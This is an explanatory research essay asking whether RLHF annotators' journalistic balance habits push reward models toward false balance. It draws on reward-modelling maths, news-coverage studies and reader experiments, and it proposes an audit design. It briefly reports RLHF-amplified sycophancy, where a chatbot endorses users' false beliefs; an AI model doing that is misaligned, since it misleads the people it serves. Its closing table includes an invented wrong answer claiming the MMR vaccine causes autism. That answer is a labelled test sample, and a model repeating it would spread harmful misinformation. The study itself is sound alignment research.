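# Do preference annotators carry journalistic balance norms into reward models?

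## How annotators' choices become a reward, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chatbots on people's opinions of their answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They fit a second model to those choices so that it can score answers nobody has judged, then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. The method became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It suits qualities such as clarity or tact, which people recognise easily but can't write down as a formula. However, anything else that sways people's choices can also affect the score.

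One influence on annotators' choices may be a habit familiar from journalism, where reporters learn to give opposing sides of a dispute comparable space and respect. This works well for a dispute over taxes but badly for one over whether the earth is warming, because equal space makes a weak claim look stronger than it is. If annotators follow a similar rule when judging chatbot answers, training could push chatbots towards presenting settled facts as open debates. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, and some of it suggests the opposite.

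### Collecting the choices

The judges are annotators, people whom a developer pays or invites to say which of two or more answers is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual arrangement. A developer hires a data company, and the two agree on written instructions that set out priorities and awkward cases. Annotators then see answers side by side and mark their preference on a scale, which may have five points with a tie in the middle, or eight points and no tie. Developers often record only which answer won and discard how strongly the annotator preferred it.

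The result is preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) represents each record as a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer the annotator chose. The paper separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both answers to every prompt about vaccines and autism reject the link, even a large number of labels would not show whether annotators prefer balance. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other one. An annotator who picks a balanced answer over a garbled accurate one may therefore have no preference for balance.

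Many teams use language models to label preferences. Lambert puts the price of one such judgement at less than a cent in 2026, compared with a dollar or more for a human one. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the habits of human annotators still matter.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two rewards into a probability:

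P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives answer A a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is one point higher and about 88% if it is two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the probabilities. During fitting, the developer's software adjusts the model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators made.

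The formula can also be inverted. If a share P of annotators choose A over B, the reward gap that reproduces their choices is ln(P / (1 − P)). A modest majority for one kind of answer therefore gives it a specific reward advantage.

This approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one true ranking. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to two underlying assumptions, that each annotator has a preference about the answers and that the task captures it. They think both are reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but less so when the judgement is unfamiliar or depends on values. An annotator with no opinion still has to choose an answer, and the reward model is trained on that choice like any other.

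### Training the chatbot against the reward

In the last step the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert derives the optimum by showing that the whole objective amounts to matching a reweighted version of the starting model. In that optimum,

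final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

In Lambert's notation, a small β means a weak penalty and a strong push towards high rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/β where Lambert uses β, so a large β in that survey means a strong push.

An invented example shows what the two formulas do together. Suppose 60% of annotators choose a falsely balanced answer over an accurate one. The reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), about 0.41. Let β be 0.1, and let the chatbot have only these two answers available, with the balanced one starting at 10%. Training multiplies the odds of the balanced answer by exp(0.41 / 0.1), or about 58. The odds go from 1 to 9 against to about 6.4 to 1 in favour, and the balanced answer ends at about 86%. Three annotators in five preferred it, and the chatbot now gives it more than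 four times in five. The outcome depends heavily on the inputs:

| Annotators choosing the balanced answer | Starting probability | β | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.1 | 86% |
| 52% | 10% | 0.1 | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 1 | 14% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.1 | 37% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The last row matters as much as the first. If annotators lean towards accuracy, the same arithmetic all but removes the balanced answer.

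Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out this mechanism for a related fault, a chatbot's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. To test its direction, they had a model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on prompts where the reward model gave agreeing answers the higher average score, and it fell on the other prompts. So the sign of the reward gap is informative in practice, at least for that fault, though its size may not be.

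The 86% is at the upper end of what to expect. The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the annotators' shares exactly, which would take unlimited data and capacity, and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs only approximate both. It also assumes that the two answers differ in nothing else the reward model scores, but real answers also differ in length, tone and completeness, and any of these can outweigh 0.41 points. The calculation starts the balanced answer at a fairly high 10%. Shapira and colleagues show that training has little to amplify when the starting model is already confident of the right answer. RLHF is also only one of several training stages, and training on checkable answers or written rubrics may have the opposite effect.

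The example also uses the same 60% for every pair. The average difference in reward depends on the average of the log-odds, which a few lopsided pairs can dominate. If 60% of annotators choose the balanced answer in each of nine pairs and only 2% do in a tenth, the balanced answers win nine pairs out of ten and 54% of all choices, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of the other answers. An auditor who reports only a win rate can therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

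Halpern and colleagues note, however, that many developers replace several annotators' labels with the majority's. This can make the gap larger than in the example. With five annotators per pair, each with a 60% chance of choosing balance, the majority favours balance about 68% of the time, and the gap rises from 0.41 to about 0.77.

### What counts as false balance

Under the balance norm, reporters should present the views of legitimate spokespersons for each side of a significant dispute and give the sides "roughly equal attention". For example, a story about a proposed rent cap follows the norm if it quotes a tenants' group and a landlords' association at similar length. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) takes this definition from the media scholar Robert Entman, and found balanced accounts in just over half of US newspaper coverage of human-caused warming.

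The balance norm produces false balance when applied in the wrong place. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*, a philosophical paper on journalism, defines false balance as presenting two sides of a debate as more equal than the evidence justifies. The paper describes three forms: giving a dissenting expert as much attention as the scientific consensus, setting a non-expert against an expert, and answering evidence with something irrelevant, such as citing one cold winter to dispute a report on climate change. A chatbot asked whether vaccines cause autism would create false balance if it gave one paragraph to the studies that find no link and a matching paragraph to people who "remain concerned".

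Whether equal treatment is a fault depends on the question. "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" is a settled question because it is empirical and the evidence and relevant experts overwhelmingly support the answer no. "Should schools turn away unvaccinated children?" is a value question because two people can agree on every fact about vaccines and still answer it differently. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, made a similar distinction. He argued that giving each side's best arguments equal weight is a check against bias on political and social issues, but that on scientific questions it implies an equality of evidence that does not exist. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* warns against the opposite error of treating value judgements as matters for experts alone.

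A weight-of-evidence answer can mention the other side and still be accurate, as long as it makes clear which side the evidence supports and how strongly: "Some parents still suspect a link, but large studies have looked for one and found none." This is the kind of answer to compare with a falsely balanced one. A curt "no" would make a poor comparison because annotators may dislike it for being curt.

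### Three claims in one question

To say that annotators carry journalistic balance norms into reward models is to make three claims at once:

1. Annotators prefer balanced answers to accurate ones on settled questions.
2. They do so because of a norm they hold.
3. The reward model learns the preference and passes it on to the chatbot.

Each can fail even if the others hold. Annotators may simply prefer the accurate answer. Evidence on their general tastes does not settle the question. After filtering out questions with objectively correct answers, Movva and colleagues found that annotators liked neutral language in one dataset and disliked expressed uncertainty in another.

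Annotators may favour balance because of the journalistic norm or for reasons unrelated to fairness. The norm is a plausible cause because false balance often stems from a sincere wish to avoid bias, according to *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a taxonomy of slanted writing, and an annotator who is trying to be fair could easily share that wish. But labels don't record motives, so two annotators who make the same choice for different reasons leave identical data. Evidence for the norm therefore has to come from other sources, such as surveys of annotators or experiments that vary their instructions.

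Transmission can also fail. Settled questions may be too rare in the data for the reward model to learn a pattern specific to them, or the starting model may already favour the facts too strongly for training to shift it. The three chatbots tested in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) showed almost no false balance, even when users voiced scepticism about science. That result is equally consistent with failed transmission and with annotators who never wanted balance.

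### Other routes to the same result

Several explanations compete with the norm, and an audit has to keep them apart.

Annotators may choose a balanced reply because their instructions ask for neutrality, though Lambert writes that it is an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. They may not know the answer and choose balance because it is safe, as journalists do when they lack the time or expertise to check a claim. They may doubt the consensus and prefer an answer that leaves room for their own view. This would be a form of self-agreement, which Shapira and colleagues suggest as one source of sycophancy. They may also be responding to style, since two-sided answers tend to be longer, gentler and better organised. Finally, the reward model may already favour balance before it is trained on annotators' choices, because it began as a language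 model trained on large amounts of text, including news.

The way reward models are fitted could also lead them to favour balanced answers, even if no annotator prefers balance. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward each answer can receive, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their average share of wins against the other candidates. This rule, which voting theorists call the Borda count, tends to favour compromises.

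Suppose a chatbot has four candidate answers to whether vaccines cause autism: an accurate "no", a false "yes", a falsely balanced answer and a refusal. Sixty per cent of annotators know the truth and rank the answers, from best to worst, accurate, balanced, refusal, false. The other 40% believe in the link and rank them false, balanced, refusal, accurate. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the accurate answer wins 60% of the time against each rival. The balanced answer wins 40% of the time against the accurate one, 60% against the false one and 100% against the refusal, for an average of 67%. The reward model therefore scores the balanced answer highest, although no annotator ranked it first and most preferred the accurate answer to it. An auditor who looked only at the scores would wrongly infer that these annotators prefer balance.

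## What research on news found about balance on settled questions

The idea that annotators carry a balance norm draws on several decades of research on newspapers and their readers. That research is solid on some points and weaker than its reputation on others. Its best-known figure describes newspaper coverage of climate change from 1988 to 2002, and one of the two researchers who produced it has since helped show that climate coverage no longer matches it.

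### Why reporters quote both sides

A reporter on deadline who hears two incompatible claims about something like the safety of a pesticide usually can't work out which is right. If the story quotes both, it is true as a record of what people said, whichever claim is right. Tuchman (1972), in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, argued that much of the point of doing this is to protect the reporter. Reporters face deadlines, possible libel suits and reprimands from their superiors, and they respond by claiming that their work is objective, a practice Tuchman called a "strategic ritual". If someone attacks the content of a story, the reporter can only appeal to news judgement, so it is easier to point to a procedure, such as having quoted other people instead of offering an opinion.

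On this account, balance is "a surrogate for validity checks", as the media researchers Dunwoody and Peters put it in a passage that Boykoff and Boykoff quote. Balance also has a more respectable origin. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) traces balance and objectivity to the period when journalism became a profession and set itself apart from the partisan press. A rule against taking sides had obvious value for readers used to party newspapers.

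The balance rule doesn't specify which sides qualify. The sociologist Herbert Gans, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, described reporters as picking out "the dominant, most widespread, or most vocal positions" and then presenting both sides. A small group can therefore qualify by being loud, whatever its evidence, and interest groups understood this. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, in which industry opponents of climate action proposed to spend $600,000 on media relations and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

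So false balance on climate had at least two causes, the reporters' norm and a supply of people eager to be quoted. The timing suggests that the supply mattered a good deal. In 1988 and 1989, most of the US coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff sampled stressed the human contribution to warming, in line with the science. Balanced accounts overtook such coverage in 1990, although the reporters' norm was not new. Boykoff and Boykoff attributed the shift to the growing politicisation of the issue and the emergence of a small group of influential sceptics.

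### How often newspapers printed false balance

Boykoff and Boykoff searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for "global warming" and found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002. They read 636 of them, leaving out editorials, opinion columns and letters, and sorted the 340 that dealt with the human contribution to warming into four categories.

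McAllister, Maxwell Boykoff and colleagues did a similar study of coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people independently coded each of 4,856 articles, with 89.6% agreement. The team set aside 2,194 articles that weren't about the causes of climate change, which left 2,662.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Four US newspapers, 1988–2002 | 17 newspapers in five countries, 2005–2019 |
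|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to both views | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Human contribution emphasised | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| Doubt emphasised | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| Human contribution only | 5.9% | 0.1% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. The later sample includes letters and editorials, whose writers never had to follow the balance norm. The bottom category also seems to have changed meaning. In the earlier study it held stories that gave only the case for human-caused warming, while in the later one it held claims that humans are the sole cause. As a result, the later study's accurate category includes articles that take human causation for granted. One example is a 2009 report on a US senator's plans for an emissions bill, where the quoted passage contains no dispute to balance.

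These differences are too small to explain the drop. Even if half of the accurate articles in the later sample didn't belong there, the share with false balance would only rise to about 10%. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* appear in both studies, and in the later one their rates of false balance were 6.9% and 3.9%. McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to stop making blanket statements about "balanced" climate coverage. They note that other researchers still often cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a continuing problem.

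One rival explanation for a biased reward model is that it learned false balance from news text before any annotator was involved. On climate, at least, training on newspapers from 2005 to 2019 would mostly have had the opposite effect. The explanation is still possible, since archives also contain the 1990s and newspapers are only part of the training data for language models, but it is weaker than the 2004 figure suggests.

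The least accurate newspapers also show why an auditor shouldn't treat every inaccurate text as a product of the balance norm. In Canada's *National Post*, only 70.8% of articles gave the consensus view. However, 20.0% leaned towards denial and just 9.2% were falsely balanced. The UK's *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* had a similar split, with 18.8% and 8.8%. McAllister and colleagues note that these papers lean to the right, and one-sided denial looks more like politics than like an excess of fairness. (The differences between these papers and the rest reach statistical significance only at the lenient 10% level.)

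Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming and found that 78.2% gave balanced accounts of the options, which ranged from voluntary and cautious to mandatory and urgent. They counted this as bias because scientific bodies had called for mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the paper found a real problem in how journalists described the science, but objects that it confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because whether to impose mandatory cuts is a value question, and giving both sides similar space may be right. The paper's 52.6% figure is therefore the one to cite for false balance.

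False balance looks worse when researchers count people rather than articles. UC Merced's *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows* describes a project that tracked climate scientists and contrarians across about 100,000 media articles. LeRoy Westerling, one of its three researchers, said the media were "balancing" experts with a handful of people who mostly weren't scientists. The two findings are compatible if many reporters mention contrarians in order to dismiss them. McAllister and colleagues cite earlier work by Brüggemann and Engesser that found a shift from objective-style balance to quoting contrarians and explaining why they are wrong.

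The research above covers one topic, but the political scientist Eric Merkley examined coverage of ten, including vaccination, nuclear power and genetically modified foods, on which scientists or economists largely agree. The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, lists his sources as six newspapers, three cable networks, three television networks and the Associated Press, going back to 1980. The more than 280,000 stories typically emphasised arguments in line with the experts and only occasionally cited contrarian ones, so false balance was not the usual failing. However, they almost never mentioned that the experts agreed. *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley's 2019 dissertation, calls discussion of that agreement "extremely rare" and finds that it usually appeared among the claims and counter-claims of politicians.

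A chatbot answer can fail in the same way if it gives three correct arguments for the safety of genetically modified food and quotes no opponent, but doesn't tell the reader that scientists regard the matter as settled. An audit that looks only for opposing views would miss this failure.

### What two-sided accounts do to readers

In several studies from 2013 onwards, Dixon, Clarke and their colleagues gave people newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Some versions presented only the dominant expert view that there is no link, while others also reported claims of a link. Readers of the balanced versions saw experts as more divided and less certain than readers of the other versions did. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) reviews these studies and two with mixed results. Corbett and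 Durfee (2004) found that a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, but a mention of contrary studies did. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that pairs of conflicting articles raised perceived uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

These designs share a weakness. If readers know only what a balanced article tells them about expert opinion, it is fairly reasonable for them to conclude that experts disagree. Koehler therefore told all participants exactly how the experts were divided, and tested whether a pair of opposing quotes could still distort their perception of expert opinion.

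Three of the experiments used films. Participants saw how many critics had reviewed each of ten unnamed films favourably, unfavourably or somewhere in between, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics had largely praised five of the films and had split over the other five. One group saw only the counts. Another group also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. The excerpts contained very little information about the overall score, but the estimates of participants who saw them differed less between the praised films and the other five.

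The effects were d = 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The largest came from the experiment in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. The distortion was modest on the 100-point scale. In the first experiment, people who saw the excerpts gave the good films an average of 88.4, while people who didn't see them gave an average of 90.0.

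Koehler's last experiment is closer to the cases that worry media critics. Each of 393 participants saw one economic statement and the percentage of a real panel of economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. They split 38% to 36% on whether a higher minimum wage would make jobs noticeably harder to find for low-skilled workers. Some participants also read one comment from each side. The comments lowered how much agreement participants perceived, almost entirely on statements where the economists did agree. They also made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement on those statements to guide government policy.

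The effect on perceived agreement was again small (partial η² = 0.028, or about 3% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained). Perceived agreement didn't depend on whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

Koehler offers several possible reasons but does not test them against each other. One is that people are bad at allowing for how quotes were selected. Seeing two positions may also lead them to assume an even split, and open conflict may lower their confidence in any conclusion.

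### Whether stating the consensus repairs the damage

*When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reported a more hopeful result. In three experiments on climate change, participants read contrarian views either alone or paired with the consensus view. Both presentations lowered their estimates of how far experts agree, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. But the estimates didn't drop among participants who afterwards read a weight-of-evidence statement, which described the broader consensus among experts, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved closer to the science. Rapp's university, Northwestern, was slightly more cautious in *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), which described the effects only as weaker after the statement.

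Koehler's experiments and those of Imundo and Rapp both found that a dissenting view lowers readers' sense of how much experts agree, even when a mainstream view appears beside it. They appear to disagree about whether consensus information corrects this, since it left some of the distortion in place in Koehler's experiments and removed it in Imundo and Rapp's. Much of this difference could come from what each compared. Koehler gave everyone the consensus figures and measured how much adding quotes lowered perceived agreement, while Imundo and Rapp exposed people to contrarian views and measured how much a consensus statement restored it.

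An invented example shows how both results could hold. A reader starts out thinking that 65% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, drops to 60% after reading a contrarian, and rises to 80% after a consensus statement. The reader's estimate ends 15 points higher than it began. But if the consensus statement alone would have raised it to 85%, the contrarian still lowered the final estimate by five points, and Koehler's method would detect that effect.

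Climate leaves plenty of room for such a rise. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), the public puts agreement among climate scientists at around 57–67%, when the real figure is about 97%. Koehler's participants already had the exact figures, so they had no such gap to close. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differed in topic and in how they worded the consensus information. Koehler deliberately chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions, whereas many people have strong opinions about climate.

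For chatbot answers, this suggests that a clear statement of the consensus prevents most of the misunderstanding, though a prominent dissenting quote can still mislead readers. Koehler cites an experiment by Kortenkamp and Basten (2015) in which describing an expert as one of the few who disagree did not entirely remove the effect. The Journalist's Resource reports work by Teresa Myers and colleagues in which numbers corrected misunderstandings of the climate consensus better than words such as "most". It also describes an experiment in which 759 people read versions of an invented story about pharmaceutical pollution. The version that told readers where experts stood made them more certain about what scientists believed, which in turn made them more certain about their own beliefs.

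More recent experiments broadly support the claim that dissent influences readers, but the effects can be very small. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), participants believed a scientist's claim slightly less if the person disputing it had relevant expertise, with average ratings of 5.94 against 6.24 (d = 0.14). Imundo and Rapp found that the contrarian's expertise made no difference, but that result was for perceived consensus, and such a small effect is easy to miss. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports an experiment with 755 participants in which a short piece of climate misinformation lowered both perceived consensus and belief that humans cause climate change. The experiment compared misinformation with a neutral task, so it supports the result for contrarian claims on their own but provides little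 evidence about balance.

Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled the research and found no evidence for the objection that stating the consensus hardens sceptical readers' views, although such messages may irritate conservatives. But Merkley found in a survey experiment that expert agreement was less persuasive to people who distrust intellectuals, particularly after they had read anti-elite rhetoric.

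### How the BBC revised the norm

Some news organisations have rewritten their rules in response. In 2011 a report for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, suggested that some of the broadcaster's science coverage suffered from false balance. According to Koehler, the BBC then offered its reporters workshops on the problem. In 2014 the Trust stressed the importance of trying to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making that clear to audiences. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* also reports that the BBC and other news organisations had begun to give more information about how much support each view has.

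The 2014 wording still leaves room for dissenters. Under it, reporters should supply the context that Merkley found missing from most news, but Koehler's experiments suggest that a little distortion would remain even if they always did. Some specialist reporters wanted to go further. The Journalist's Resource describes research by the journalism scholar Sara Shipley Hiles on an elite group of environmental journalists who regretted covering climate change as a controversy. They came to favour stories based on mainstream scientists, with "little, if any, ink" for sceptics.

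"The journalistic norm" can therefore mean two different rules. The older rule gives each side roughly equal attention, and the newer one gives each side attention in proportion to its evidence. An annotator who follows the newer rule would choose an answer that reflects the evidence over a falsely balanced one. Evidence that annotators think like journalists would not, on its own, show that they favour false balance.

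### From readers to annotators

The content studies show that writers produced false balance, at least on climate and at least until the early 2000s. The experiments show that it misleads readers about what experts think. Neither kind of study measured which version readers preferred, and the answer isn't obvious, because a balanced article can mislead someone about vaccines and still strike that person as evasive. Surveys on whether the public wants balance address that question more directly.

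One result is loosely about preference. *When quotes matter* (2014) describes an online experiment in which science communicators judged press releases about climate science. They considered a release more newsworthy when a quote from an outside expert introduced controversy. But they were professionals judging news value, and qualities that make a story newsworthy can make a chatbot answer worse.

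Tuchman's explanation doesn't transfer easily to annotators either. Quoting both sides protects someone who has to publish a claim and answer for it. An annotator publishes nothing and is unlikely to be sued for libel over a label. The closest equivalent would be a worry that choosing the blunter answer will look biased to whoever checks the work. Annotators may well have that worry, but it differs from the pressure Tuchman described and would need its own evidence.

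Koehler's result may carry over to annotation more directly, because an annotator who compares an accurate answer with a falsely balanced one reads the consensus and the dissent side by side, much as Koehler's participants did. If this makes the experts seem more divided, the balanced answer may look more accurate, and even an annotator with no preference for balance could choose it. An auditor could easily test this conjecture by asking one group of annotators how far experts agree before they see the two answers, and asking another group afterwards. The auditor would then check whether the second group gives lower estimates, and whether those lower estimates go with choosing the balanced answer more often.

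## Choosing settled questions and writing answers that isolate balance

To find out whether annotators prefer false balance, an auditor needs questions with known answers, and pairs of answers that differ only in how they treat the dissenting view. Poorly chosen questions can make annotators look biased when they aren't. Suppose one in eight of the auditor's "settled" questions is still open. If annotators sensibly choose the balanced answer 90% of the time on those and have no preference on the rest, they will choose balance 55% of the time overall. The auditor could easily mistake that for a preference for false balance.

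### Sorting the questions

Besides settled questions and value questions, there are open empirical questions, which evidence could answer but hasn't yet. One example is the effect of a higher minimum wage on low-skilled jobs, which divided the economists in Koehler's experiment. An answer that gave only one side's view would mislead people.

The Association of Health Care Journalists makes a similar distinction in its glossary entry *False balance (false equivalence)*. It encourages reporters to include many perspectives on matters of opinion and on questions where the evidence diverges, but advises them not to add a dissenter for balance when the consensus is strong enough to count as fact.

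An auditor can sort prompts in five steps:

1. Ask whether two people who agreed on every relevant fact could still give different answers. If so, at least part of the question is about values.
2. Reword the factual part so that a study could check it. "Are vaccines safe?" is too vague. "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" names one vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) and one outcome.
3. Look for a systematic review, which gathers and grades the studies on a question, an assessment by an independent scientific body, and a survey of relevant experts.
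4. Call the question settled if at least two of these strongly support the same answer and none contradicts it. For a survey, "strongly" could mean that 90% of experts agree. Otherwise, call the question open.
5. Give a random sample of the prompts to independent experts, who sort them without seeing the auditor's labels, and report how often they agree.

Each kind of evidence in step 3 has a weakness that the others can offset. A survey's result depends on who counts as an expert. A review that finds "no evidence of a link" may mean that many good studies found nothing or that hardly anyone looked. Scientific bodies work slowly, and politics can affect their wording. For example, governments approve the policy summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line.

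The 90% threshold is a judgement call. The auditor should set it before collecting any choices, then check whether the result changes at 80% or 95%.

Raw agreement between experts can look better than it is when most prompts belong to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts sort 100 prompts and agree on 85. If each puts 80% of them in the settled category and 10% in each of the other two, they would agree on 66% by chance. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That is too low to trust the labels, so the auditor should tighten the definitions, have the experts sort a fresh sample, and drop any prompt from the settled set if they still disagree about it.

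### Splitting mixed questions

Real prompts often combine several kinds of question. "Should we bring in a carbon tax to stop climate change?" contains at least four:

| Part of the prompt | Kind | Suitable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the climate? | Settled | A clear yes |
| Would a carbon tax cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules? | Probably settled: 93% of Koehler's economists agreed, but step 4 requires a second source | Yes, with the level of agreement |
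| How far would a particular tax cut emissions by 2040? | Open | A range, with the reasons for the uncertainty |
| Is the cut worth the cost, and who should pay? | Value | The main positions, fairly described |

If the auditor doesn't split the prompt, an annotator who picks a two-sided answer may reasonably be responding to the last row. Only the first row clearly belongs in a test of false balance, as a separate prompt.

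For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose 20 policy issues driven by values rather than settled questions, asking "do you favor carbon taxes?" instead of "is climate change occurring?". Their results therefore can't show whether people want balance on settled questions, though parts of their method are useful for testing this.

Splitting a topic doesn't always yield a settled question. The Association of Health Care Journalists gives breast cancer screening as a topic where the evidence is contradictory and people disagree about what to do, so splitting it yields one open question about the evidence and one question about values.

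The wording of a prompt also matters. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* kept value-laden items apart from its main analysis, divided the rest into established facts and myths that the user asserts, and phrased each item in five ways so that no result depended on a single wording. An audit of annotators should also keep asserted myths separate. If a user writes "I'm sure the MMR vaccine caused my son's autism", an annotator may choose a softer answer out of tact towards a parent, a problem that a neutral question avoids.

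### When the consensus may be wrong or political

Experts have agreed on things that turned out to be false. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that a bacterium causes many of them. An audit at the time might have counted the right answer as a mistake.

This is a real limitation, but the method is still useful because a chatbot can only follow the evidence that exists when it answers. The audit should therefore test whether annotators prefer answers that match that evidence. The auditor should record the date of each label and the sources behind it, and repeat the analysis with each topic left out in turn. If the apparent bias disappears when one topic is left out, that topic or a mistaken label may explain the result better than balance does.

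A second worry is that officials may simply declare a consensus. A recent American case shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on an official statement in either direction. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to state on *Autism and Vaccines*, a web page for the public, that studies had found no link between the two. In November 2025, Koda reported for CNN, the agency changed the page at the direction of health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The CDC called "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim" on the revised page because studies had not ruled out the possibility. It also alleged that health agencies had made the claim to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

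The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, but Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the updated version still described the claim as not evidence-based.

The research didn't change in the same way. The World Health Organization's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025) updated a series of reviews from 2002 to 2012 that had consistently found no support for a causal link. (Thimerosal is a preservative that contains mercury.) According to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025), WHO's vaccine safety committee examined 31 studies from several countries and reached the same conclusion. Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* reported in August 2026 that Kennedy's own research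 project had still produced no evidence of a link. A week earlier President Trump had ordered a reduction in childhood vaccine recommendations, but that order isn't evidence about what causes autism.

An auditor should take one point on CDC's revised page seriously. The page quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and vaccines for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A 2021 government review found no new studies on that question. Having too little research on a vaccine is different from having research that looked for a link and found none. But the page also reports that reviews of the MMR vaccine found no association with autism, with a high strength of evidence. CDC objected that this evidence is observational and can't rule out effects on vulnerable subgroups, but almost no claim that something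 is harmless could meet that standard.

The WHO committee still supports the broad claim that vaccines don't cause autism, but the narrower question about MMR is the better test item because the evidence on it is stronger. An annotator who looks up the answer on the CDC's website may choose the balanced reply out of trust in a government agency rather than a preference for balance. The auditor should therefore record whether annotators could search the web and which sources they used.

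### Four answers to one question

Wikipedia's due-weight rule is one standard for deciding how much space to give a dissenting view on a settled question. Editors cover viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, not their popularity with the public. They can leave a tiny minority's view out of a general article but describe it in an article about that view. Similarly, a chatbot needn't mention autism when a parent asks what the MMR vaccine protects against, but when a parent asks about autism, it can describe the suspicion that the vaccine causes it. The rule depends on a judgement about which sources are reliable, so it can't replace the sorting above.

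These invented answers to "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" are each 49 words long:

| | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct verdict alone | No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Large studies have found that vaccinated children are no more likely to be autistic than unvaccinated children. MMR stands for measles, mumps and rubella, and children usually receive it as an injection in two separate doses, several months or years apart. |
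| B | Correct verdict, with dissent described and weighed | No, the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. Large studies have found that vaccinated children are no more likely to be autistic than unvaccinated children. Some parents still suspect a link because signs of autism often appear soon after vaccination, but that is the age when they become noticeable. |
| C | Both views, no verdict | People disagree about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found that vaccinated children are no more likely to be autistic than unvaccinated children. Some parents suspect a link because signs of autism often appear soon after vaccination. Each side has reasons, and both deserve a hearing. |
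| D | Wrong verdict | Yes, the MMR vaccine causes autism. Many parents have noticed the first signs of autism in their children in the days and weeks after vaccination. MMR stands for measles, mumps and rubella, and children usually receive it as an injection in two separate doses, several months or years apart. |

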